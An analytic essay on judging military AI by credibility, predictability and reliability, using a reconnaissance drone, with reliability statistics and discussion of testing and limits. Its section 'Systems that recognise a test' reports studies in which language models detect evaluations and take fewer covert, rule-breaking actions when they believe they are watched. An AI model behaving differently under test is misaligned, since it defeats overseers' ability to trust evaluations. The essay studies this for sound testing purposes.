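Even good calibration covers only what the drone reports. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that ordinary detectors give no explicit uncertainty for the areas outside their detections. An analyst who sees no alert over a wood may tell the patrol that the wood is clear, but the drone has not estimated how likely the wood is to be empty, so there is no score to check. To find out how often areas without alerts are actually empty, testers need to know where all the vehicles were, including those that produced no alert.

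### Belief that the output has not earned

Few analysts will ever see a calibration error, but they do see a message, and its appearance can persuade them. Tseng and Fogg cite experiments in which cool colours and a balanced layout made an interface seem more trustworthy, and another in which people found a device more credible when it was labelled a "specialist". Neither the design nor the label affects whether the information is right. A score of 90 per cent can also persuade, because such an exact figure looks like a measurement, but the software would produce a score even for an irrelevant picture, such as one of a combine harvester.

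Fluent writing has a similar effect. A clear, well-organised intelligence report by a person is some evidence that the writer understands the subject. A language model, a program that generates text, can write just as clearly when its facts are wrong, as in the case of the misidentified Chinese cargo. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes an American exercise in which AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. If the bad plans look as finished as the good ones, somebody has to check all ten, and a commander in a hurry may not wait for the checks.

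Asking the software to explain itself does not remove the difficulty, because an explanation is a story about a decision and a compelling one need not be true, as Balis and O'Neill (2022) point out in *Trust in AI*, the RUSI study. Showing the analyst a probability helps only if she can use it. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people who worked in or with British defence, including a former air force engineer who had also been a regulator. He said that many operators do not understand probabilities or graphs, and that his side was working on more meaningful visual indicators. He also said, "I trust something because I'm told to." In Tseng and Fogg's terms this is reputed credibility, and how far it is justified depends on the tests behind the order.

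Checking a system's output is the best protection where it is possible. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, explains that when software identifies enemy vehicles, people can in principle verify an identification and retrain the software if it was wrong. When generative AI is used for intelligence analysis or planning, it is much harder to say what would show that an assessment or a plan was correct. An Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* similarly favors narrow uses, in which operators still have a fair idea of what the result should look like.

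A warning about a source may also wear off. When Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again after four weeks, the students tended not to connect what they had read with who had written it, and their scepticism about the untrustworthy sources had faded. Later psychologists doubted how much more persuasive a discredited message becomes over time, since much of the change in such experiments comes from the credible message losing influence. Either way, anyone who passes on the drone's report should include its confidence score.

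### Testing what people say about the system

Honesty in its ordinary sense matters for claims about the drone. The maker knows the most about the drone and also gains the most from a favourable account of it. A commander should therefore want to see the tests, many of which will be simulations because nobody can stage enough real battles.

Tseng and Fogg note that simulations follow rules that people wrote, which may be flawed or biased, so the simulation itself needs to be tested. This test, which engineers call validation, measures how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended purpose. For the drone, a team could place 100 vehicles on a range, fly over them, and then simulate the same flights at the same height and in the same light and weather. If the real drone finds 70 vehicles and the simulated one finds 90, the simulation overstates how well the drone detects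 vehicles.

If both find 70, the team should still check whether they missed the same vehicles. If the real drone missed vehicles under trees and the simulated one missed vehicles in shadow, the totals agree by luck, and the simulation will give wrong answers for a forest. The team should also predict the results of new flights before flying them, because anyone can adjust a simulation until it fits past flights. Even a simulation that passes should be trusted only for conditions like those in the comparison. Computer-generated images bring the same problem into the data. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) reports a gap between simulation and reality in a well-known collection of aerial images that includes artificial ones.

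Expert opinion is a weaker form of validation. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) surveyed twelve people with military command experience about what a simulated environment for research on such teams should contain. All twelve worked for Sonalysts, the company building the environment. It was meant to resemble a new American concept for linking sensors across the armed services, but when asked how teams under that concept were organised, five of the twelve gave some form of "I don't know", the most common answer. The survey was a reasonable way to start the design, but it could not show that the finished simulation matched reality.

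Independent testing is stronger evidence than the maker's word, partly because the independent tester chooses the conditions. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University measured some of the cars on ordinary roads and found much higher emissions, and in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating. A laboratory that honestly repeated the official test would have got the same result as the company. An independent test of the drone therefore adds little if it uses the maker's pictures and the maker's definition of a correct detection. An army is also not fully independent if its generals have already staked their reputations on buying the drone.

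Some secrecy is justified, but it makes outside checks harder. If the conditions in which the drone fails were published, an enemy could park its vehicles where those conditions hold. But secrecy also keeps this information from legislators and researchers. Maven is an American system that analyses images and other intelligence to find targets. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its rate was below 30 per cent. Outsiders rarely get figures like these, which they can use to judge official claims.

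In March 2026, after a missile killed at least 168 people at an Iranian school, more than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had helped select the school as a target. The members were still waiting for an official explanation when Air Force Times reported on the matter. Former officials blamed people and outdated data, not the software. They may be right, but the public cannot check. Researchers face the same obstacle. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard called their access to a defence organisation "an unusual privilege". Governments can give cleared outside testers the secret results and publish a summary. Everyone else must then rely on the testers' reputation, which is better than relying on the maker's.

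### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to behave differently under test, and some AI models may do the same without being designed to. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

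A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, so researchers need to test separately whether recognition changes behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, trained models not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. In tests of one model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts, describes such recognition as increasingly common.

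These experiments used language models in artificial situations, and the drone's vehicle detector is far too simple to show the effect. The effect could matter for larger military systems such as Maven, which, according to Air Force Times, includes a language model that ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

Suppose a planning program would break a rule of engagement in one real mission in ten. If it recognises four tests in five and always obeys the rule in those, testers will see a violation in only one test in fifty. Running a thousand more tests would only measure that lower rate more precisely. A pass is therefore weaker evidence for the program than it appears, though a failure is still strong evidence against it. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real operations. They can also check a random sample of ordinary missions,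 though a violation there may harm real people.

### Whether credibility is a separate criterion

A sceptic could argue that credibility adds nothing to reliability and predictability. If the drone's function is to label vehicles correctly, its reliability is the share of labels it gets right. If the maker claims that the drone is reliable and predictable, the commander can already use an assurance case to judge the evidence for that claim. On this view, calling a drone credible only means that there are good grounds for thinking it reliable and predictable.

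For claims about the drone, the sceptic is mostly right. A drone does not get worse when its maker lies about it or its test results become secret, but people then have less justification for their beliefs about it. Credibility should not be scored as a third property of the drone, alongside predictability and reliability, because the drone's score would then depend on the conduct of its sales staff. A regulator should instead ask whether the testers are independent and the simulations have been validated before accepting any figure, including one for calibration.

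The argument is much weaker for the drone's own reports. Temperature scaling can change a misleading 90 per cent confidence into an accurate 60 per cent without changing any label, which makes the reports more credible but the drone no better at finding vehicles. Reports can even become more credible while detection gets worse. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects.

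An army could make accurate scores part of the drone's required function, as the sceptic might suggest, so that a badly calibrated drone would count as unreliable. But it would still have to measure calibration separately, because a success rate doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. The analyst also uses the scores to decide which reports to doubt, which she can't do from an overall success rate of 60 per cent. If the scores are accurate, and some reports get 95 per cent and others 25 per cent, she can send patrols to the first group and ask for another flight over the second.

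Good calibration alone is not enough, however. A drone that attached 60 per cent confidence to every report, and was right 60 per cent of the time, would have an ECE of zero, but its identical scores would not help the analyst decide where to send the patrol.

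## What predictability means and where it breaks down

A commander has to consider a drone's predictability before it takes off, whereas an analyst judges a report's credibility after it arrives. When the commander asks what the drone will do at a particular place and time, he may mean what its software will do, how it will fly or what consequences its flight will have. He may know the answer to one of these questions but not the others.

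### Software, behaviour and effects

Software is predictable if the same input always produces the same output. An engineer can check this by giving it the same picture of a tractor a thousand times and seeing whether the label or score changes. The score may change slightly, because processors that do many sums in parallel do not always add the numbers in the same order. Engineers can usually prevent this, though doing so slows the software. The drone's behaviour is predictable if somebody can foresee where it will fly and what it will report in a given place. Its effects are predictable if somebody can foresee what will follow, such as a patrol driving into a minefield to look at a tank the drone reported.

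The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a similar distinction between process and outcome in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for diplomats. It defines predictability in a narrow sense as knowing how a system carries out its task, and in a broad sense as knowing what will result. The ICRC holds that all autonomous systems are somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger their actions. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, since users often cannot tell how the software reaches its output.

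Nobody needs to foresee everything a system will do, a point *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes about AI in general. The commander can leave the choice of hedges to the drone, but if the drone sends its reports to a missile launcher, he needs to know what the launcher might fire at.

### How fixed software produces unforeseen flights

Suppose the drone follows a simple rule. It reports any object that its software scores above 0.8, and it turns back for a closer picture of anything between 0.5 and 0.8. On Monday it passes a hay trailer under a tarpaulin, scores it at 0.49, flies on and finds a column of trucks on the main road. On Tuesday a thin cloud softens the shadows, the same trailer scores 0.51, and the drone turns back. This takes three minutes, and by the time the drone reaches the main road, the column has disappeared into a wood.

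A drone's software can do nothing random and still be hard to predict. Replaying a flight's sensor data through it would reproduce the flight every time, but nobody has that data before the flight. There are also too many possible flights to check easily. If the drone meets 20 doubtful objects and may or may not turn back at each, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of turns. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi et al., 2022) distinguishes between outputs that follow logically from how a system works and outputs that somebody could have foreseen at deployment. A system can produce results that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseen.

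Some writers trace the difficulty to mathematics. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes two researchers who take results by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church to show that nobody can ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. That claim is too strong, because engineers can prove things about a particular program without running it, for example that the drone's navigation software never selects a waypoint outside the search area. Henry Rice's theorem from the 1950s shows only that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour. Engineers struggle to predict the drone mainly because they don't know what its camera will see, and theorems about programs do not help with that.

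### Predictability and understandability

Diplomats often mention predictability together with understandability. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should ideally do what people expect it to do (predictability), and for intelligible reasons (understandability).

A person can predict what a system will do without understanding why, or understand how it works without being able to predict it. After forty flights, an operator may know that the drone always circles silage bales wrapped in black plastic, without knowing why. The engineer who built the detector may know exactly why, but he can't predict the drone's route if he doesn't know how many bales the farmer has left out this week. Understanding, which Lee and See would call knowledge of the process, helps most in situations the operator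 hasn't seen before.

Understanding the system is also necessary after a flight, when there is nothing left to predict. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) explain in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research, that people reviewing an attack have to work out why the system behaved as it did and whether those responsible reasonably anticipated the effects. An operator who knew only how the system usually behaves would be little help to them.

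Spazian and colleagues add that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, because both depend on the environment and on the people trying to understand the system. However, *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, a short summary of Holland Michel's study, reports that he recommends standard metrics for grading both. The two positions are compatible only if a grade includes who was predicting and in what conditions.

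### Where foresight fails

**Unfamiliar data.** Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from the data it learned from. This can make even "frozen" software, which no longer learns, unpredictable. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) gives two reasons. The training data may represent the task poorly, or the software may have fitted them so closely that its results are erratic for inputs that fall between the training examples. The drone might label every training picture of a tank correctly and still fail to recognise the same tank from a slightly different height.

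Knowing that conditions will change doesn't always tell an operator what the drone will do. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on cameras that detect drones, notes that season and weather alter both the scene and the contrast between target and background. For a drone that looks for tanks, snow could make a dark tank easier to find and a whitewashed one harder. Teams can test for such effects in advance, at least in the conditions they think to simulate. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) built six sets of simulated aerial images, each with different weather, and a detector for each set, then tested the detectors on mixtures of weather.

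Another approach is to monitor the drone in flight and raise an alarm when its pictures stop resembling the training pictures. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines how long such tools take as well as whether they notice the change. Delay matters because a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would cover five kilometres of unfamiliar ground before a five-minute monitor reacted. Some such alarm is necessary, since systems that work well in one context are often poor at noticing that they have left it, as the philosopher David Danks said in an interview, Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*

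Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns". When UNIDIR released his 2021 study of data problems, he described the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" needs qualifying, because a test team may foresee that the drone will mistake some farm machines for armoured vehicles without knowing which machine or when. Spazian and colleagues find legal responsibility unclear here, because perhaps nobody is responsible for a fault that nobody could specifically anticipate, yet knowing that all such systems fail may itself be a reason to anticipate harm.

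**Deception.** An enemy, unlike bad weather, searches for the drone's weaknesses. Danks told Increment about "passive hacking", in which an attacker changes the machine's surroundings rather than the machine itself, such as by putting tape on a stop sign so that self-driving cars read it as a speed limit. If tests find a fault in one flight in a thousand, that rate holds only if future flights are like the tested ones. Once an enemy discovers the fault, it can occur on every flight.

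The enemy can also corrupt what people see. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a tank crew whose sensor feed has always been accurate until an adversary secretly replaces it with a false one showing civilians in front of the target. The feed's good record gives the crew no warning. Repairs may come too late to help, because opposing commanders keep adapting to each other while large networks take days to train, as *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) observes.

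Two systems that each follow an easily understood rule can still produce absurd results when they interact. In 2011 one Amazon bookseller's software repeatedly set the price of a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's software set its own price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised the prices by about 27 per cent, and the book reached more than 23 million dollars before anyone intervened.

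Something similar could happen with two drones that share reports. If each raises its score for an object when the other has reported it, both may identify a trailer as a tank with high confidence after a few exchanges, even if they were unsure at first. The analyst then receives two reports that look independent but are not. Spazian and colleagues warn that such hidden interactions can occur within a single system as well as between systems, and that backup measures meant to reduce the risk can make the system more complex. For example, an army that adds a second detector to check the drone's first must also test how the new detector interacts with the other components.

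**Learning in use.** Suppose the drone learns from each report the analyst rejects. During a tiring week she rejects several correct reports of vehicles under trees, and the drone gradually stops reporting them. Two drones that were identical when they left the factory may soon behave differently. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues accept in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that adaptation can improve performance, but they count it among the things that make behaviour harder to foresee.

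"Grokking" usually describes a network suddenly beginning to handle new examples well during training, long after it has learned its training examples. A drone whose network is frozen cannot do this in battle, so *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) overstates the risk for such drones when it warns that weapons may develop unforeseen behaviour through grokking. However, freezing also prevents the drone from learning to see through the enemy's new camouflage until engineers retrain it.

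**Long or wide missions.** Between a human decision and its effect, things change, and a longer mission leaves more time for them to do so. Suppose each hour of flight brings a 2 per cent chance of a situation that nobody planned for, independently of the other hours. The chance of at least one such situation in *t* hours is

$$1-(1-0.02)^t$$

which is 2 per cent for one hour, about 18 per cent for ten and about 38 per cent for a full day. The real chance would vary from hour to hour, and a wider area would raise it because the drone would meet more kinds of place. In a weapon the gap matters more. The ICRC's concern is that users of autonomous weapons do not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

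### Limits on area, time and task

The ICRC and Blanchard and colleagues both suggest reducing this uncertainty by restricting where a system operates and for how long. The ICRC would also restrict its task and environment. These limits reduce the number of situations in which the detector can make mistakes, although they do not make it easier to understand. Engineers can often enforce them with software much simpler than the detector. A geofence, for example, only has to compare the drone's position with a boundary.

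Suppose a commander restricts the version of the drone that reports straight to a launcher to a square of farmland four kilometres across for 20 minutes. Scouts can search an area that small beforehand and confirm that nobody lives there. The time limit leaves less time for people to enter after the search. A person on foot covers less than two kilometres in 20 minutes, but a car at 60 kilometres an hour could enter the square and cross it in four. The commander would therefore have to close the roads or choose a much shorter time. He could also limit the task to tracked vehicles moving in a column, which would exclude a lone tractor and most of the other objects that confuse the software.

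Each restriction has a drawback. A district of 400 square kilometres contains 25 such squares, and if scouts have to search each one, the army may lose more time than it saved by removing the analyst. Single tanks hidden in barns fall outside the task. An enemy who works out the boundary can wait just beyond it. Even a simple limit such as a geofence can fail, because it relies on the drone's position estimate, which an enemy may be able to corrupt with false satellite navigation signals.

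Losing contact raises a similar problem. Devitt suggests that a drone which normally combines its own identification with human confirmation and other intelligence might have to withdraw if it lost those links. That is a sensible rule, but it would let anyone able to jam the links force the drone to withdraw. Danks was wary of relying on an off button for a related reason, because the enemy would try to press it. He preferred to have a person who can assess both the system and the situation make a decision before launch.

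How tight the limits should be depends on the possible harm. Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting a British safety principle of reducing a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, with less risk acceptable as the stakes rise. A wide area and a long flight might be reasonable for the drone that reports to an analyst, but limits tight enough to make the drone connected to a launcher safe might leave very few missions worth flying.

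### Roff and Danks on trust without predictability

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that limits and testing are not enough for the more autonomous machines that armies may want. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can trust a tool if its behaviour is predictable and reliable.
2. A weapon that deserves to be called autonomous will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war.
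3. Soldiers would therefore need a deeper trust in it, like the trust between people, which depends on understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. Present ways of buying such weapons, training with them and deploying them do not let soldiers develop that trust.

In their talk slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call the trust suited to tools "thin" and the deeper kind "thick". To trust a rifle, a soldier needs only to know what it will do, but to trust a comrade she needs to know why he acts, because training cannot cover every situation in which she will depend on him. They conclude that soldiers currently have no way to come to trust autonomous weapons.

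The claim about tools is plausible, provided the predicted behaviour is acceptable. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article that replies to critics of such weapons, gives the example of missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in front of them, even a civilian transmitter. Soldiers' views on trust seem to fit the thin version. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, surveyed American service members and found that their trust in AI systems depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and oversight. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, an article on the same survey, reports higher trust in non-lethal, supervised and precise systems. The survey asked about a hypothetical war, so soldiers who had worked beside such machines might answer differently.

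Most of the disagreement is about whether autonomy removes predictability. Roff and Danks discuss machines that recognise changes of context and plan beyond their immediate goal, which they describe as probably near-future. Danks has also described autonomous weapons as systems whose functioning is not entirely predictable to the person who deploys them. If autonomy is defined this way, the claim that it removes predictability is partly true by definition, and it applies to fewer machines. The reconnaissance drone turns back at hedges, but it makes no plans of the kind Roff and Danks describe. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues more generally that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another.

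Blanchard and colleagues place unpredictability on a spectrum and doubt that either extreme occurs in practice. A machine's hardware and software limit what it can do, and no army would or should deploy a completely unpredictable one. The most direct reply to concerns about unpredictability is therefore that a system kept within limits can stay predictable enough. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a machine that clears an enemy trench within a small area and a short time. Artillery crews may shell a purely military trench without making new judgements between shells, so a machine restricted to the trench arguably needs no new human judgement either.

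The comparison with a distant gun crew is weaker when soldiers try to surrender. The crew cannot see them, but the machine may have a camera pointed at them, and the law forbids attacking people whom one recognises, or should recognise, as surrendering. The ICRC agrees that limits help, but doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) is more optimistic about making them highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. Both sides accept that narrow uses are the easiest to justify, but they disagree about how many useful missions are narrow enough, and analysing the concept of autonomy cannot settle that.

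If predictability fails, soldiers may not need thick trust instead. They could control the weapon more closely or decline to depend on it. McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, finds that regulatory discussions concentrate on control and hardly mention trust. Roff and Danks concede in their slides that concepts such as belief and desire may not apply to these machines, so a soldier who trusted a weapon's values might be trusting something it does not have.

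Still, part of their idea survives in engineering terms. Suppose the drone's designers treat missing a tank as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that an object is a tank, $C_m$ the cost of a miss and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm, the drone should report whenever $p\,C_m$ exceeds $(1-p)\,C_f$, which means whenever

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}=\frac{1}{1+10}\approx 0.09$$

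An operator who knows this ratio knows something like the drone's priorities. She can expect it to report even when the evidence is weak, including in a country where she has never flown it. If the designers had reversed the ratio, the threshold would be about 0.91 and the drone would not report in most doubtful cases. Danks told Increment that in novel situations people need this kind of knowledge about what a system prioritises. But the software has to estimate *p*, and its estimates are most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

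The claim about present practice is the easiest to test and the most likely to go out of date. Roff and Danks suggest that armies assign specialised handlers to weapons, as they do to dogs, train each weapon with its whole unit, and change how they develop and buy such systems. *Principles into Practice*, guidance on the ethics of British military AI, sets their argument beside a defence ministry policy that requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their lives. The policy is a partial answer, but assessors can monitor a drone for years without the soldiers who depend on it learning anything about it.

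Handlers might predict the drone better. Dogs are opaque too, and armies rely on them because handlers get to know them over long periods. This familiarity looks more like good prediction than insight into the dog's values, which weakens the case that soldiers need thick trust. But unlike a dog, a drone can change overnight with a software update, so a handler who has spent a year with one version may have to start again with the next.

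### Predictable to whom

A complex machine, like a dog, may be predictable to someone who knows it well but surprise everyone else. Article 36, a British organisation that works on the control of weapons, therefore focuses on users, who are responsible for using a system appropriately, and argues that they lose the ability to predict its behaviour if they do not understand it well enough. Taddeo and colleagues similarly want rules to address the human-machine team and not the AI alone.

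One could measure the difference. Before each of 50 flights, the operator might predict in which of ten fields the drone will report a vehicle. If 430 of her 500 predictions are correct, she scores 86 per cent. But if the drone reports a vehicle in only one field in ten, always predicting "no report" would score 90 per cent. The drone is predictable to her only if she beats that figure. The designer and a new operator could take the same test, and the gap between the two operators' scores would show how much the training helped.

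These people also need to predict different things. The designer needs to know how the software responds to each kind of input, to find faults before anyone flies the drone. The operator needs to know roughly what the drone will do next, so that she notices when it does something else. The commander is responsible for what happens on the ground, so he needs to know the worst harm the drone could plausibly cause within the area and time he has set. Spazian and colleagues note that requiring people to understand and anticipate such systems may burden them more than conventional weapons do. A commander who cannot meet that requirement has a reason to choose a simpler weapon.

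The drone should be unpredictable only to the enemy. If it always searches the valley from south to north, tank crews will learn when to move, so the army might randomise the route. This also makes the flight harder for the operator to predict, but that need not trouble the commander as long as the search area, duration and reporting rules stay fixed.

Civilians are in the most difficult position. The family in the farmhouse wants to know whether a parked vehicle could cause a missile to land near them, but they cannot take the training course for the drone. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on remote warfare in Afghanistan and Pakistan in which the constant threat of drones led some children to stop going to school. An army could tell families that its launcher will not fire within 500 metres of an inhabited house, but enemy tank crews would hear this too and might park beside the houses.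 The army could more safely publish where and when it has banned the system altogether, for example around hospitals, since the enemy probably knows where those are and would gain little from the information.

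## What reliability means and how it is measured

Reliability concerns how often a system does its job. A drone may do its job on almost every flight even if nobody can predict its next move. Of the three criteria, reliability has the most settled definition because engineers have long estimated it. Reliabilityweb's *Introduction to Reliability Engineering* defines it in the usual way, as the chance that an item carries out its required function for a stated period, under stated conditions, and does not fail. For the reconnaissance drone, the function might be to report armoured vehicles and their positions, the conditions might be daylight over open farmland, and the period might be a four-hour flight.

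Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the American standards institute NIST, leaves this to the engineer and the customer. Suppose the drone finds a tank but reports its position 150 metres off. An analyst who wants to know whether there is armour in the valley would call that a success, but a missile crew would not. Two test teams could agree on what happened in the same 100 flights and still report reliabilities of 95 and 70 per cent because they defined failure differently.

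### The constant failure rate

The simplest model assumes that a part is equally likely to fail in any hour of use, however old it is. Call this failure rate λ. If one cuts a flight of *t* hours into *n* short slices, the chance of surviving each slice is about 1 − λ*t*/*n*, and the chance of surviving the whole flight is that number raised to the power *n*. As the slices get shorter, the result approaches

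$$R(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

which is the reliability formula in NIST's *Exponential*.

Suppose the drone's engine fails on average once in 500 flying hours, so λ is 0.002. The engine has about a 99.2 per cent chance of lasting a four-hour flight and about an 82 per cent chance of lasting 100 hours. If the camera and the radio have the same failure rate, and the three parts fail independently, engineers multiply the three reliabilities and get 97.6 per cent for the four-hour flight.

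In this model, a drone that has flown 400 hours is as likely to survive its next flight as a new one. This assumption is reasonable for accidents such as a bird strike or a chance electronic fault, but wrong for a part that wears out. NIST recommends the model for the long middle stretch of a product's life, after the badly made units have failed and before wear sets in. For wear, engineers use models in which the failure rate rises with age. In one of NIST's examples of such a model, about 30 per cent of a maker's fuel pumps fail in their first 4,000 hours of use. The same model implies that about 48 per cent of the survivors will fail in the next 4,000, whereas a constant rate would give 30 per cent both times.

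Engineers have sometimes assumed a constant failure rate because it was convenient. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes how an American military handbook for predicting reliability came to make this assumption, with one generic rate for each type of component. Critics had objected that proposals to model the physical causes of failure were too complex and unrealistic.

The model fits engine failures much better than detection errors. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that software does not wear out as hardware does. If the drone's detector labels a certain hay trailer as a tank, it will probably do so on every flight that passes the trailer at the same height in the same light. The number of errors also depends more on what is on the ground than on hours flown, so the drone might make none in an hour over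 a lake and a dozen in an hour over a harvest. Errors also come in runs. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) describes cases in which a heat camera adjusted its contrast and the software then missed targets.

Even fixed software has a probability of failure, because nobody knows in advance which pictures it will meet. Zhao calls the mix of situations that a user will meet, with their frequencies, the operational profile. The failure probability for each task is then an average over that mix:

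$$p_{\text{fail}}=\sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

where *P*(*x*) is how often situation *x* occurs and *F*(*x*) is how often the system fails in it. Suppose the drone mislabels 2 per cent of objects over farmland and 20 per cent over woodland. An army that finds 90 per cent of its objects over farmland will see an error rate of 3.8 per cent. An army that finds 90 per cent of them over woodland will see 18.2 per cent, with the same drone and the same software.

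### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose an army wants evidence that the drone labels objects correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. The cleanest possible evidence is a series of trials without a single failure. If the true reliability is *R* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or $R^n$. The army wants this probability to be small for any drone that falls short of the claim, so it chooses a limit α, often 5 per cent, and requires

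$$R^n\le\alpha$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln R\le\ln\alpha$. Since ln *R* is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln R}$$

For 99 per cent reliability and an α of 0.05, this is 2.996/0.01005, or 298.1, so the army needs 299 trials. The table shows how fast the number of trials grows.

| Reliability claimed | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Days at 20 trials a day | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
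|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2 | 44 |
| 99% | 299 | 15 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 150 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 1,498 | 46,050 |

The "95 per cent confidence" means that a drone with a reliability of 99 per cent or less would pass at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a drone which passes has a 95 per cent chance of being 99 per cent reliable. The test is demanding for the maker, since even a drone that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has only about a 74 per cent chance of passing.

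A test can allow failures, but with one failure allowed, the 99 per cent claim needs 473 trials instead of 299. The team has to set the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand, because even a mediocre drone will eventually pass if its maker may restart the count after every failure. The trial mentioned earlier, in which 285 of 300 reports were correct, supports a reliability of about 92 per cent at the same confidence. That is enough to claim that nine in ten reports are correct, but not to claim the 95 per cent observed in the trial.

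Showing that a serious failure is rare takes a very large number of trials. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound, since self-driving cars will sometimes kill people. Measuring the same death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. By the same calculation, to show that a drone connected to a launcher will cause a strike on an inhabited house no more than once in 100,000 targets, an army would need about 300,000 trials without such a strike.

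All of these figures assume that the trials are independent, and drone trials rarely are. Thirty objects photographed on one sunny afternoon are seen in the same light, from the same height and against the same ground. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the team ran 300 trials in ten flights of 30 objects, and ρ is 0.2, the trials provide roughly as much information as 44 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a claim of about 93 per cent reliability. When nothing fails, the team can't estimate ρ from the trials, so it has to argue for a value or spread the trials over many more flights.

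The choice of trials also affects the measured error rate. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often they will cause failures in use. A tester looking for faults would fly the drone over woodland far more often than the army will. If she ran half her trials there, she would measure an error rate of 11 per cent, while the army, which flies mostly over farmland, would see 3.8 per cent. Her results are still usable if she weights each group of trials by its share of real operations.

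Counting faults is not a substitute for measuring reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. A maker who announces that it has fixed 100 bugs in the drone may have barely improved its reliability.

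### Why the count may have to start again

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software that the claim covers. Engineers have models that project how reliability grows as developers fix faults, but these describe a trend, and a particular update can reduce reliability. The 2021 templates therefore require some new road testing for each version of a self-driving car's software.

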